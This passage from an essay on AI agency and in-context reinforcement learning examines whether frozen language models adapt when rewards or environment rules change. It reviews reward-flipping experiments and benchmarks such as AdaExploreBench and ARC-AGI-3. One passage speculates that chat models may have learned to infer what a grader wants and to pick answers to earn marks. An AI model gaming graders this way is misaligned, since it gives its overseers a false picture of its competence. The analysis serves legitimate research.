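A careful tester would break the tie as in the slot-machine example, by adding a small payment for answering "negative". An agent that labelled reviews to get them to the right desk would then answer "negative" after both prompts, and its Δ would fall to zero.

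This conclusion rests on Kenton and colleagues' definition and on an assumption about how models would behave. None of these experiments told a model that its answers would have no effect, although the answers in fact had very little. In the main runs by Zhao and colleagues, for example, the models followed the labels even though each peptide went to the model in a separate request and no answer changed the examples or the next question.

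But the cut-off test also requires that the system can find out that its answers have no effect, and the prompts didn't include this information. A capable chat model might well answer "negative" if it were told that clerks would discard its answer and that "negative" earned a point. It would then be responding to a stated consequence, and a list of labelled examples contains none. The verdict therefore applies to how a model responds to an ordinary prompt of examples, and the same model might pass the test with a different kind of context.

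### What action would require

Inferring a rule from examples could help a model to act, but only if its outputs had effects and its context included feedback about those effects. The clerks' examples provide no such feedback, because they would be the same whatever the model had answered.

Suppose instead that the model routes the reviews itself, and that its context records each code it used and whether the review reached the right desk. The chain swaps the codes without telling anyone. The next happy review goes to the complaints desk, the failure is recorded in the context, and the model tries the other code. It might be using the same ability that let it follow the clerks' reversed labels, but its evidence now comes from the results of its own actions.

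Feedback of this kind usually contains less information than a labelled example. The clerks' examples give the right answer, while a record of a failure shows only that one choice was wrong. That is enough to identify the right code when there are two desks, but with ten it leaves nine possibilities, and the model has to try some of them. Interference could make this harder, because the record still contains all the successes from before the swap.

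A model whose outputs have effects and that receives feedback would still need to take the cut-off test, because it might treat "reached the right desk" as another label to follow.

### Whether training makes correctness a consequence

One reply is that developers trained the model to be correct. During training, the algorithm adjusted the weights in response to each error, so whether a prediction was right did have consequences. The model follows patterns in its context because doing so reduced its errors. On this view, the model is trying to produce correct answers, even if nobody uses them.

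The reply is right that a prediction can be a decision, as it is for the critic in an actor-critic system. Training a language model could pass the test in a similar way. Different text would have produced different weights, and the training algorithm would have had nothing to adapt to if the errors had stopped depending on the model's predictions.

However, this makes the training process the agent, or the model and that process together, as with the thermostat and its designers. If the frozen model keeps following reversed labels when nobody grades its answers, its response in use doesn't depend on grading.

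The cut-off test can't treat correctness as a consequence of the answer if "correct" just means that the answer agrees with the rule. The answer would be right or wrong even if nobody checked, but no experiment could make correctness independent of the answer. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use variables that are logically independent and that experimenters know how to change. A grader's mark is a better choice, since a grader could award marks at random and tell the model so.

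Such an experiment would be most informative for chat models, because their later training often rewards whole replies. That training may have taught a model to work out what a grader wants and to use the examples in a prompt as clues. If the model stopped following reversed labels after learning that the marks were random, and instead gave a fixed answer that earned a small reward, that would be evidence that it had chosen its earlier labels to earn marks.

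## Learning from rewards in the prompt

A log of a model's past answers and their scores shows how well those answers did, which worked examples don't. Researchers have trained some networks to learn from such logs. It is less clear whether a general-purpose language model learns from its earlier scores when someone pastes them into the prompt, and two recent studies reached nearly opposite conclusions.

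### Networks trained to learn from rewards

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used one reinforcement learning algorithm to create another. Their network is recurrent, which means that it reads its input one step at a time and carries a set of temporary numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. They trained it as follows:

1. The software draws a new problem at random, such as a bandit with unknown payoffs.
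2. The network plays it for several episodes. At each step it receives the current state, its last action, the reward for that action and a signal that shows whether an episode has just ended.
3. The hidden state carries over between episodes, but the software clears it before the next problem.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a problem.

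The weights change slowly, over many problems, while the hidden state changes quickly within each one. After training, only the hidden state changes, so it serves the same purpose as a written log for a language model. Training rewards the total over several episodes, so the network does better if it finds out early how the problem works. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that this objective implicitly teaches the network to explore. The two-round transformer in the slot-machine example did not take later rewards into account in this way.

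On bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls, the trained network won 83.5 times on average, compared with 82.8 for the best hand-designed algorithm and 49.9 for random pulling. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 times and the best hand-designed algorithm won 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate that algorithm, it caught up, so the slow learning in step 4 probably caused the gap.

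Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, relied on imitation from the start. They ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, including its early blunders. They then trained a transformer to predict each next action in these histories by minimising

−Σ log π_θ(a_t | s_t, C_t),

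where the context C_t holds the preceding actions and rewards and is long enough to span several episodes. The original algorithm improved as it went along. To predict its next action, the transformer therefore can't just copy the last episode, and has to work out what a slightly better one would look like. In a new task the context starts empty, and the transformer fills it with its own actions and rewards.

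Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer in the same way on the play of experts who had already mastered each task, and it mostly failed to learn new tasks. They tested both networks in a simulated dark room, where a player has to find an invisible goal, after filling the context with another player's mediocre play. The expert-trained network continued at roughly that level, while the network trained on learning histories kept improving until it was close to optimal. The latter needed a context of two to four episodes to learn this well, which makes sense if it improves by comparing episodes.

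### When the best arms change

A network could do well on new bandits just by remembering which arms usually gave rewards in training. Laskin and colleagues checked for this with a ten-armed bandit. The rewards lay under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test, so a network that relied on its memory of training would have kept pulling the wrong arms.

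The network trained on learning histories adapted nearly as well as UCB, the bandit algorithm that produced those histories. UCB favours arms that have given high rewards or that it has rarely tried. The RL² network and the expert-trained network did not adapt this well, although RL² had easily learned bandits like those it was trained on.

This is useful evidence on the objection that training fixes all of a frozen model's responses in advance. The weights didn't change after training, and they encoded a strong expectation that was wrong in the test, but the induced policy followed the actual rewards. The test wasn't entirely new to the network, since even-numbered arms had given rewards 5% of the time in training. The result therefore shows that the network could overcome a habit, but it is weaker evidence of how the network would handle a problem unlike any it had met.

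Xie and colleagues are not very surprised when a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm ends up behaving like one. They find RL² more intriguing, because its training only rewarded good actions, yet a learning procedure emerged. But the imitating network did better on the causal criterion here, since it adapted to a wider range of changes.

### Exploration as a by-product of prediction

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer to predict the best action in a given state from a log of actions and rewards in the same task. Each training example includes the log, the state and the correct answer. They didn't use learning histories, and the actions in the log can be random. In a new task, the transformer starts with an empty log, samples an action from its predicted probabilities,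 adds the action and its result to the log, and predicts again.

Nobody trained this network to explore, yet on five-armed bandits it explored about as well as algorithms designed for the purpose. A smaller case shows why. Take two arms whose payoff probabilities are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and suppose the log shows a single win for the left arm. A win makes each possible payoff probability x for the left arm more likely in proportion to x, which gives it a density of 2x. The right arm is worse than x with probability x. So

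P(left is better | one win) = ∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3.

In two thirds of the tasks that could have produced this log, left is the correct label. A network that predicts labels accurately will therefore give left a probability of 2/3, and if it samples its action from that prediction, it will try the right arm a third of the time. As the log grows, the network's predictions become more confident, so it explores less.

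Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws a set of payoffs at random, weighting each possible set by its probability given the evidence, and picks the arm that would be best if those payoffs were the true ones. Bayesian statisticians call this posterior sampling, because the probabilities given the evidence are called the posterior. Lee and colleagues proved that under certain conditions their transformer is equivalent to a posterior sampler.

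### Performing like a Bayesian without being one

Those conditions include ideal training. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether the equivalence holds for networks trained in practice. They tested for two properties that any posterior sampler must have.

The order of the evidence shouldn't matter. In the two-armed example, a win followed by a loss on the left arm should lead to the same prediction, 1/2, as a loss followed by a win. More generally, only the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm should affect the prediction. Chen and colleagues rearranged logs so that the rewards ran from lowest to highest. In other tests, they replaced each arm's individual rewards with different ones that had the same total. They checked whether the predictions changed on average.

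The other property is that, under a posterior sampler's own predictions, the next observation should leave its probabilities unchanged on average. With an empty log, left has a probability of 1/2. A pull of the left arm is equally likely to win or lose, which would change that probability to 2/3 or 1/3, and the average of those is 1/2. To test this property, Chen and colleagues built two variants of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer that predict rewards as well as actions, so that they can simulate how a log might continue.

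All the networks failed the first test in every setting. Both variants also failed the second, except that one passed in two settings. Yet in bandits with normally distributed rewards, one variant earned almost exactly as much as Thompson sampling. Forcing the network to ignore order didn't solve the problem, because it still reacted to changes in individual rewards that left the totals the same.

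The paper's tiny p-values show that the networks deviate from the Bayesian ideal, but not that they deviate by much, because with 5,000 logs per test even a very small average difference would be statistically significant. The causal criterion requires the policy to change appropriately with the payoffs, and a network can achieve that with a cruder method than Bayesian inference. But the result means that two logs containing the same evidence in different orders may induce different policies, so an experimenter who compares logs should also vary the order of the evidence.

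### Pasting scores into a prompt

Most language models have had no training of this specific kind. Earlier studies tested them mainly on bandits, in set-ups like the one from Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), which *DORA Explorer* (2026) also uses. The models often needed outside help and still did worse than standard algorithms. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) used tasks in ordinary language and reported much better results.

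The method changes only the prompt. The model answers a question, the answer gets a numerical score, and the software adds both to the prompt, with the word "Reward" before the score. Then the model tries the same question again. In the main version, the instructions alternate between requesting a response completely different from all earlier ones and requesting one that uses the earlier responses to get a higher reward.

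One task was the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. (Given 2, 3, 4 and 8, for instance, 8 × (4 − 3 + 2) works.) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced the solutions, and a second copy of it scored each step from 0 to 3 according to whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. After 50 rounds, the model had solved 90% of the 100 problems at least once. Sampling repeatedly without memory solved 49%, and Reflexion, in which the model writes comments on its failures, solved 44%.

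The method also did well in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science experiments. With GPT-4.1 mini, its best score so far on each task averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 75 for repeated sampling and 83 for Self-Refine, another method that relies on written self-criticism.

To test whether the rewards mattered, Song and colleagues ran one version with every reward set to zero and another that left the rewards out and always asked the model for something different. Both did worse than the full method. The second comparison is hard to interpret because that version also removed the instruction to build on good attempts. The first leaves the instructions unchanged, but a reward of zero marks even the model's most promising attempts as worthless, so the model might abandon them.

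In another, more persuasive experiment, they gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers that had appeared after its training ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent tries scored 0.44 on average, and methods based on self-criticism stopped at about 0.46, but the model that saw its scores reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. It couldn't have known the real wording from training, so the scores are the obvious source of the improvement. However, the reward doesn't penalise extra words, so a model can also raise it by writing longer abstracts. A control with random scores would have been worth running, because it would improve too if the abstracts simply grew as the context filled up.

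Song and colleagues describe their evidence as a kind of duck test. The model's answers improve with experience, they improve less with a short memory or without rewards, and the model can switch between exploring and exploiting, as one would expect of a reinforcement learning algorithm. However, other processes may produce the same behaviors.

### What reversing the rewards should do

One such process is imitation. A prompt full of attempts at a problem shows the model what the problem is like, what format the answers take and which ideas are available. The model might do better on the next attempt because of this information, even if the scores had no effect on it.

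Kwon and colleagues separated the two explanations by leaving the attempts as they were and changing the scores beside them. In one condition they flipped each reward r to

r′ = r_max + r_min − r,

so that the best attempt appears to be the worst and vice versa. In their coding tasks the reward is the fraction of tests that a program passes. A program that passes 90% of them gets a score of 0.1, and one that passes 20% gets 0.8.

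Flipping the rewards is close to an intervention on a utility mechanism, Ũ, which here is the rule that sets what each answer earns. The flip reverses this rule for every attempt, and the log records the results, so the model has a chance to adapt. When we marginalise the log, as in the bandit graph, there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃ if the flip changes the model's answers.

Kwon and colleagues compare two hypotheses, that the model learns from reward and that it imitates. Their prompt gives the model a programming task and describes the numbers as success rates on tests, so a third hypothesis is that the model's goal is to write working code. A model with this goal would have no reason to follow a false success rate. It would use the numbers as evidence of what works, and might disregard them if it could tell that the highly rated program was broken.

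| If the model… | Flipped rewards | Random or missing rewards | A bad attempt labelled as the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| seeks high scores | It learns to write failing code and does worse than with no memory | Most of the improvement disappears | It repeats the attempt much more often |
| imitates what it sees | No change | No change | It repeats the attempt as often as before |
| tries to solve the task and uses scores as clues | It does worse, unless it can tell good attempts from bad | Some of the improvement disappears, unless it can tell good attempts from bad | It repeats the attempt somewhat more often |

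### What reversing the rewards did

In their first experiment, Kwon and colleagues let Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, attempt the same tasks repeatedly while the log of its attempts grew. It had 50 attempts at each coding task and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. With correct rewards, it did clearly better than with no memory, but it did about as well when the rewards were random or missing. On one set of coding tasks, correct rewards beat random ones by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.064 to 0.075. Flipped rewards lowered the coding scores slightly, but the scores were still far closer to those with correct rewards than to those with no memory.

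A model that sought high scores should have got steadily worse under flipped rewards, so this result is strong evidence against the first row of the table. It doesn't distinguish as well between the other two rows.

The second experiment covered six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. For each coding task, a model saw the same five attempts in every condition, but with different rewards. Seeing the attempts with correct rewards did not help in 213 of the 360 combinations of task and model. It helped in another 133, but random or flipped rewards helped at least as much. Correct rewards beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14.

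The figure of 14 is surprisingly low even for models that ignore rewards. If the three kinds of reward made no difference and one of them always scored highest by luck, correct rewards would win in about a third of the 147 cases with an improvement, or roughly 49. The likely explanation is that there were many ties, which Kwon and colleagues count as evidence that the rewards didn't matter. But if a model solves a task every time, whatever the rewards, its scores can't show whether it is sensitive to them. When the log was allowed to grow, correct rewards beat both alternatives in as many as half the improvements on one of the coding benchmarks, somewhat more than luck would give. The count of 14 therefore makes the rewards seem less important than they were, though the average scores also suggest that they mattered little.

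Their third experiment avoids the problem of ties by measuring probabilities. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten attempts at a task and calculated how much more probable one attempt, τ, became because it was in the log M:

Δ(τ) = log π_θ(τ | M) − log π_θ(τ | M without τ),

averaged over the tokens of the attempt. For the worst attempt in the log, Δ was 0.416 when the log contained no rewards. Showing its true, low reward reduced this to 0.360, and labelling it as the best raised it to 0.474. The model therefore reads the rewards and responds in the right direction, but weakly. Adding a reward changed Δ by at most 0.058, or 14% of the effect of merely seeing the attempt. (The gap between a true low reward and a false high one is 0.114, or 27%, which is arguably the fairer measure of what flipping does.)

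The model's written answers show a similar pattern. Without a log, 16.3% of them happened to match one of the ten attempts, compared with 34.3% when the model saw the attempts without rewards. Marking every attempt as a complete failure lowered this only to about 27%, and an instruction not to imitate the failures left it at 30%. Moving the best attempt to the end of the log had a much larger effect, raising the share of answers that repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

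The attempts didn't have to make sense either. Kwon and colleagues shuffled the lines of programs, spliced programs together so that they no longer ran, and put the actions in ScienceWorld attempts in the wrong order. The model did about as well with these altered attempts as with the originals, though attempts at a different task helped much less. The result with altered attempts is very similar to a 2022 finding that random labels in worked examples barely hurt a model's performance. Kwon and colleagues conclude that what people call in-context reinforcement learning is, in this simple form, ordinary learning from examples.

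### Why the two studies disagree

Song and colleagues also examined attention heads in Qwen3-32B, the components that determine which earlier text the model draws on. They found that 29% of those examined responded to whether an attempt carried a high or a low reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Kwon and colleagues accept that models read rewards, but disagree with Song and colleagues about how much the rewards affect the answers.

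Part of the difference may come from the models. GPT-4.1 is considerably more capable than Qwen-3.5-9B, the model Kwon and colleagues tested in most detail. Qwen-3.5-9B averaged below −30 in one of their ScienceWorld comparisons, because the simulation deducts 100 points for a disastrous mistake. A model that can barely do a task may not be able to work out why one attempt scored more than another. But GPT-5-mini improved in 39 of its 60 coding tasks, and correct rewards beat the alternatives in only 2 of those, so ability can't be the whole explanation. Kwon and colleagues did not test any model known to have more than 100 billion weights, and both studies used models well behind the strongest of late 2026.

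Letting the model reason in writing probably matters as well. Xie and colleagues note that the results of Song and colleagues depend on chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Kwon and colleagues mostly asked for code or a single action with no explanation. In an appendix, they report that when Qwen-3.5-9B could write a short thought first, it repeated the best attempt in 5.7% of its answers and the worst in 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. They report no matching test with flipped rewards, so the model may have recognised the better program by reading it and ignored its score.

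Wording had some effect too. In ScienceWorld, flipping the rewards made no visible difference when they were numbers, but it hurt performance somewhat when they were words such as "failure" and "partial success". Song and colleagues instructed the model to alternate between trying new ideas and seeking higher rewards. Kwon and colleagues report that telling a model to explore, exploit or reason about rewards did not change their conclusion.

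Song and colleagues' choice of score also favours methods that produce more varied answers. Their figure of 90% counts every problem that the model solved at least once in 50 rounds, so a method can do well even if its later answers are no better on average. An instruction to be completely different encourages this variety. However, Song and colleagues point out that variety without rewards did much worse, and their method also did better than the others when they plotted each round separately. Kwon and colleagues report the score of each attempt, which variety alone doesn't improve.

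I suspect the most important difference is how much the rewards add to what the model already knows. Scores are nearly redundant for a set of ten programs, because a competent programmer can often see which ones work by reading them, and the task description makes clear what success would be. In the experiment with unseen abstracts, the model could find out which of its guesses were right only from the rewards. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a Llama model had to sort messages into categories with meaningless names and had only feedback to learn from. On a set of banking questions, its accuracy stayed at about 2% with the simplest way of presenting the feedback. A variant the paper calls Stochastic raised it from 3% to 58%. Feedback can evidently make a large difference when nothing else reveals the answer, but only if the software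 presents it in a form the model can use.

Many practical systems use reflections or summaries, but Kwon and colleagues deliberately left most such systems out of their study. When they replaced the attempts with a written reflection on what had gone wrong, the model repeated old attempts in only about 12% of its answers, less than with no log at all. The system in *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also has the model write feedback for itself. It first finds questions similar to the one it has to answer, treats the model's most common answer to each as correct, and tells the model whether each of its attempts matched that answer. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 7.9% to 18.8%. The system also votes on its final answer and benefits from seeing related questions, so the improvement can't be credited to the rewards. In some cases, performance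 fell again as the context grew.

### Which systems pass

Of the systems in this section, the network that Laskin and colleagues trained on learning histories has the strongest claim to meet the causal criterion. When the rewards changed, its policy changed in a direction that its training had made unlikely, and the change increased its reward. The RL² network has a similar claim within the range of problems it trained on. These experiments did not include a cut-off test, but we can predict the result. If every arm gave the same reward, the network's preference should fade, because the log would show no arm to be better than the others. If an attendant pulled the arms and the log recorded those pulls, the network would probably go on naming the best arm, because its input has no field for who pulled it. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer would almost certainly do the same, since it learned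 from logs of other players' actions.

Whether a general language model that sees its raw attempts and scores counts as an agent depends on how literally one takes the criterion. Qwen-3.5-9B repeated a bad attempt slightly more often when it was labelled good, so strictly speaking there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃, but nobody has tested whether it is terminal. If agency comes in degrees, as MacDermott and colleagues prefer, Qwen has very little, because most of its improvement would have happened whatever the rewards had been. GPT-4.1 mini in the abstract-writing experiment is a better candidate, but it has not been tested with random scores, so the question remains open.

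A model that mainly imitates can still be part of a system that responds strongly to rewards. Kwon and colleagues found that a log of the highest-scoring attempts led to better programs than a log of the lowest-scoring ones. Suppose a product's software always selects the top-scoring attempts for the prompt. If someone flipped the rewards, the software would select what used to be the worst attempts, the model would imitate them, and the product would move towards whatever now earned the most. If rewards no longer depended on the attempts, the selection would be random and the drift would stop. Such a product might pass the test even though its language model barely responded to the scores themselves.

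## Adapting when the rules of an environment change

Suppose a model sends parcels every day, and the courier North loses its best drivers to South, so parcels sent with North start to go missing and parcels sent with South start to arrive. The change lasts, it alters which choice is best, and the model has time to respond, which are the main features of a mechanism intervention. Experiments that change the effects of a language model's actions partway through a long task are therefore the closest practical version of the causal test.

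### How a model can find out

How easily a model adapts depends largely on how it learns of the change. If somebody announces it, the model only has to understand the announcement and act on it. If nobody does, the model may be able to experiment, for example by sending cheap test parcels with both couriers, but it has to think of doing so. In the hardest case, the only sign of the change is worse results, which the model has to distinguish from bad luck. If North used to deliver nine parcels in ten, the probability of two losses in a row was 0.1² = 0.01. If North now delivers only two in ten, the probability is 0.8² = 0.64. Two losses therefore favour a change by 64 to 1, although the model should also consider how rarely couriers change that much.

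A model might adapt well when told of a change but badly when it has to notice the change itself, so failure at the second is little evidence that it would fail at the first. Some evidence suggests that models can use a written account of what their actions do. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 explore unfamiliar websites before it received any tasks. Software turned its experiences into short rules, such as that clicking "Go" on a travel site opens a calendar, and put the useful ones in the context. On 48 tasks that each involved several websites, success rose from 2% to 23%. But the websites worked the same way throughout, so the rules didn't have to replace anything the model had learned there earlier.

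### A rule that changes midway

Rule drift is an unannounced mid-task change in how actions lead to outcomes. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests it directly. In one of its 256 episodes, the model plays a production supervisor who decides how to handle a series of factory orders. Each order comes with eight numbers, such as the hours of labour remaining and the trend in the production line's output. The model chooses among four actions, ranging from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another line.

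A hidden rule uses three of the eight numbers to determine how strong the response should be. In the simplest type of rule, the three numbers are put on a common scale and added up:

e = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

A higher e calls for a stronger action, so the sign of each weight w determines whether a larger number favors a stronger or a milder action. In the other three types of rule, every condition has to hold, any one condition is enough, or the numbers count in a fixed order of priority. The model receives a description of all four types but isn't told which one applies, which numbers matter, or whether and when the rule will change.

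An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the model may invent up to 16 cases, called probes, and see what each of the four actions would earn. After each batch, the software deletes the ordinary cases and the model's choices from the context but keeps the probes and the earnings. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One of the three relevant numbers is replaced by a new one, and another reverses its effect. In the factory episode, a rising output trend favors a milder action before the change and a stronger one after it. Wang and colleagues kept only rule changes that altered the best action in between a quarter and three quarters of cases, which meets Kenton and colleagues' condition that an intervention must change which policy is best.

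Falling earnings can thus alert the model to the drift, and probes can show what has changed. To score the model's choices, Wang and colleagues place each one on a scale from the worst action available (0) to the best (1). If p is the model's average and b is the average for random choices, then

calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b),

so random choices score 0% and perfect ones 100%. Before the drift and again at the end, they also ask the model which numbers matter and in which direction. The last column of the table compares its two answers with the true changes, and the score falls both for changes it missed and for changes it wrongly reported.

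| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Accuracy without drift | Accuracy with evidence supplied | Recognition of what changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | not run | not run | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 33.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 51.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
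| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 28.2% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 6.3% |

"Evidence supplied" means that the software left the old cases and their results in the context, so the model could learn without choosing good probes. Supplying the evidence added 9.4 points on average for the six models in the main comparison, and removing the drift added 6.2. With Qwen3.5-9B included, the averages are 10.3 and 5.3.

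A model can lose little from drift without adapting well. Llama-3.1-8B does about as badly with a stable rule as with a changing one because it hardly learns the rule. GPT-6 Sol also scores about the same in both settings, but it reacts to the change. It tried about 92 different probes per episode when the rule drifted and 57 when it didn't. The two settings are indistinguishable until the drift, so the extra probes must be a response to it. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model from the same family, tried about 22 with drift and 21 without.

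### How far the models recovered

In the first batch after the drift, the six models that had clearly beaten chance lost 26.9 points on average. This isn't much of a failure, since a model has no particular reason to suspect a change until its earnings fall. The last two batches are more informative, because by then the models had had at least five batches under the new rule. All six were still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their own earlier level. The causal criterion is more generous, because it applies to what a system does once it has finished learning. A longer episode might have shown a fuller recovery.

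The models were better at noticing that a different number had become relevant than at noticing that a familiar number's effect had reversed. Each replacement has two parts, the number that dropped out and the one that came in. Gemini-3.8-Flash identified 73.6% of these parts but only 27.7% of the reversals. For GPT-6 Sol, the figures were 57.6% and 21.5%. The scoring explains some of this gap, because a reversal counts only if the model gives the right direction both before and after the drift, while each part of a replacement requires only one correct direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that old beliefs about a number may also be harder to revise than beliefs about which numbers matter.

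When Wang and colleagues required models to make a minimum number of probes before each batch, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on average and by 7.9 points for GPT-6 Sol. They conclude that the models probably choose uninformative probes, though they didn't measure probe quality directly.

These scores are hard to interpret because no human played the game, though three reviewers judged whether a sample of the scenarios was plausible. If attentive people also scored about 65%, the results would not be a reason to doubt that the models adapt, since Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents. The researchers also did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

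### Unfamiliar rules that stay the same

Other benchmarks use rules that models could not have known from training, but keep those rules fixed. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games, several with rules that contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. A model plays each game five or ten times with frozen weights.

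On a scale normalised across games, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, and improved by 23.0 points between its early and late attempts. An experiment with other models shows that such improvement depends on keeping records of earlier attempts in the context, because the weights do not change, as in the slot-machine example. When the software kept complete records, Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points and Claude Opus 5 by 11.4. When it discarded them after each attempt, Kimi K3 improved by only 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5 got 5.1 points worse.

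These games resemble a mechanism intervention if we treat the ordinary workplace as the original condition and the strange one as the changed condition. A stricter test would also include a version where hard work does lead to promotion, to check that the same model then works hard.

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the situation stayed the same, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 4.1 and 3.5. Li and colleagues found that some systems had remembered what worked, such as an item's position on a menu, without working out why. Changing the details therefore helps show whether a model has learned a rule or only an action, but the benchmark does not test whether a model will give up a rule it has found when that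 rule stops working.

ARC-AGI-3 has the same limitation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, presents 135 small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions beyond being told to win, and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on the number of moves. If a good human player needs h moves for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

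(min(1.15, h/a))².

A model that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets only 1%.

In March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games that the ARC Prize Foundation uses for its leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb", November 2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% (Mowshowitz, "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka").

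All these scores come from the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Another setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At the same "high" level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the other. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already traced a threefold improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol's score to the same two features. A frozen model's ability to adapt can therefore depend heavily on what information the surrounding software preserves.

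ARC-AGI-3 provides strong evidence that frozen models can discover how an unfamiliar world works and use what they learn to reach a goal. This weakens the objection that training has fixed all their responses in advance, particularly because the private games are deliberately different from the public ones. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, but no control reverses its effect. Of these benchmarks, only AdaExploreBench requires the model to abandon a belief that used to be true.

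### Adapting in context and in weights

A frozen model can store experience in its context but not in its weights, which raises the question of how much it loses. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared storing experience in context with storing it in weights. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four environments: a code repository, a suite of office-style apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model did the tasks one after another, and the researchers scored it on each task before it could learn from that task.

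| What changes between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Context only | 49.4% |
| Weights only | 37.0% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The context figure is for the best of four ways to choose past attempts for the prompt, and the weights figure is for the better of two training methods, which was a form of reinforcement learning. Putting experience in the context helped much more than training on it. Doing both was only slightly better than using the context alone, so freezing the weights reduced performance only slightly, at least for a small model with a few dozen tasks in each environment.

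However, the best context method admitted only successful attempts, so the software handled part of the response to success. The model could have improved by imitating the attempts it saw, which Kwon and colleagues found the same model tends to do.

The rules of the environments never changed, but if they had, the way the model used its experience might have hurt its performance. With past attempts in the context, it consulted documentation less and explored less, which saved time, but it also skipped checks that it still needed. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running a test query. On the last task of one run, all 16 attempts with past experience in the context did this, while all 16 without it ran a query first. Training the weights as well restored much of the checking.

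In AdaExploreBench, this habit hurt Qwen3.8-27B when a rule drifted. With the old cases left in its context, the number of earlier probes it repeated after the change fell from 5.5 per episode to 0.1, and its accuracy fell from 37.7% to 33.8%. A long record of success can evidently discourage a model from making the checks that would show the record is out of date. Written summaries may also discourage these checks. In one of Li and colleagues' games, a system that rewrites its own instructions tried to combine two ingredients, failed, and wrote a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

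### From a verdict to a profile

Results this mixed don't fit comfortably into a yes-or-no verdict. MacDermott and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, a group of researchers who study agency with causal models, distinguish four degrees of adaptation:

- Speed is how quickly a system adapts after a change.
- Effectiveness is how well it performs after the change, compared with how well it would have performed without it.
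- Robustness is the range of changes in the environment to which it adapts appropriately.
- Retargetability is the range of changes in the utility, or what counts as success, to which it adapts appropriately.

One common measure of effectiveness is regret, the difference between the best possible result and the actual one. For the transformer in the slot-machine example, regret was 0.8 − 0.644 = 0.156. Without adapting, it would have had a regret of 0.444 after the swap. Calibrated accuracy converts easily into the same terms, because

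1 − calibrated accuracy = (1 − p) / (1 − b),

which is the model's regret as a share of a random guesser's. GPT-6 Sol's was 38% and GPT-6 Luna's was 65%.

The table gives profiles for two models, because no single model took all the tests.

| Degree | GPT-6 Sol in AdaExploreBench | GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
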